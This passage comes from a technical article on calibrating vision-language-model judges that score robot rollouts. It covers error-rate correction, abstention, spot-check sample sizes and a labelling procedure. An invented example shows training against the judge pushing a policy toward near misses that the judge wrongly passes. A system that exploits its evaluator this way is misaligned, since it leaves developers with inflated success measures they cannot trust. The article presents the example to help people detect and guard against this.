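The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore handles label shift, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both datasets. Lee and colleagues argue that this condition is reasonable because the judge and prompt don't change. For video, keeping the same judge isn't enough. In the human study, UNIVERSE was the judge throughout, but its accuracy fell sharply on rollouts from the smaller WHAM model.

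Error rates can also change when the environment and the instructions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure": a new policy behaves differently, and the judge's biases affect the new behaviour differently. The paper's test is to collect fresh labels for each new policy and check whether

average of (human label − calibrated judge score) = 0

If the average is clearly not zero, the developer should recalibrate the judge or make no claim about that policy's absolute success rate. False passes and false failures can cancel out and leave an average near zero, so sensitivity and specificity are also worth checking.

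### Letting the judge abstain

Developers can also limit errors by accepting only the judge's confident verdicts and having people judge the rest. They can gauge confidence with a measure such as the probability the VLM gives to "yes", and use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target such as 5%.

Abstention can miss errors in a new environment, because the judge can be confidently wrong there. If it scores 800 of 1,000 rollouts itself, sends the rest to people, and gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, there are 40 errors. If a new robot's failures look like successes and the error rate rises to 15%, there are 120, and the judge might not send any more cases to people. Standard statistical guarantees for abstention don't cover this case, because they assume that the labelled examples and the new cases come from the same distribution.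 *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) is one recent attempt to certify abstention for language models under distribution shift, combining it with continual adaptation.

As a safeguard, people can also check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If they check 59 and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If they find one error, they need 93 checks to reach the same conclusion. The final average must also include the unclear rollouts sent to people, because these may fail more often than clear ones.

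### Why selection and training call for fresh labels

Developers often use a judge's scores to choose between versions of a policy or to train the next version. Both uses make previously measured error rates for the judge unreliable.

Choosing the policy version with the highest score favours versions that scored well by luck. If ten versions are equally good and the judge scores 100 rollouts from each, the highest pass rate will be about 8 points above their shared average by chance. The Rogan-Gladen correction from the earlier example would increase that gap to about 10 points. Choosing by score also favours versions whose failures the judge tends to miss.

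Training can cause a larger error, because it rewards the policy for anything the judge passes. In this invented example, the judge passes 95% of successes. It also passes near misses, such as a cup held just above the plate, but rejects obvious failures.

| Per 100 attempts | Successes | Near misses | Obvious failures | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
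| Before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 57.5% | 50% |
| After training | 55 | 30 | 15 | 82% | 83% |

The policy has improved by 5 points, but the corrected score has risen by 33. The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity has fallen from 80% to 33% because most of the remaining failures are of the kind it can't detect. The RoboReward experiments showed that training with a more accurate judge can produce a better robot policy, but even a good judge needs to be checked again after the policy has been trained.

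Training with a VLM judge can produce real gains. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies inside seven world models, with a judge as one of three sources of reward, and then measured their success in the original simulator. Every trained policy beat the starting one, although policies trained in the simulator itself did better. This evidence is convincing because the simulator's measure of success doesn't depend on the judge.

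*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning in a world model. One of its tests takes the majority of five VLM verdicts on each generated rollout. It also includes trials on real WidowX arms, which can reveal behaviour that only looks successful in generated video.

### A procedure for a new environment

1. Decide whether the target is success in the video or success on the real robot. For the second, include real attempts that match some of the generated ones.
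2. Randomly choose about 100 rollouts from each policy, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Don't choose rollouts by verdict, because that distorts the measured sensitivity and specificity. Record how many are too unclear to label.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each policy, with intervals. Fifty failures are enough to reveal a fall in specificity from 80% to about 55%, but not a fall of a few points. If few attempts fail, label more.
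4. Estimate each success rate with tuned prediction-powered inference, using only labels from that policy in the new environment. If the judge adds almost nothing, report the human labels alone.
5. Compare policies using an interval for the difference between them. With 100 labels per policy and the lenient judge above, the margin is about 12 points, so a 10-point lead doesn't settle which policy is better.
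6. Report the raw pass rate, the corrected rate, the judge's error rates and the source of the labels.
7. Label a new random sample after choosing or training a policy, or after changing the world model, the judge or its prompt.
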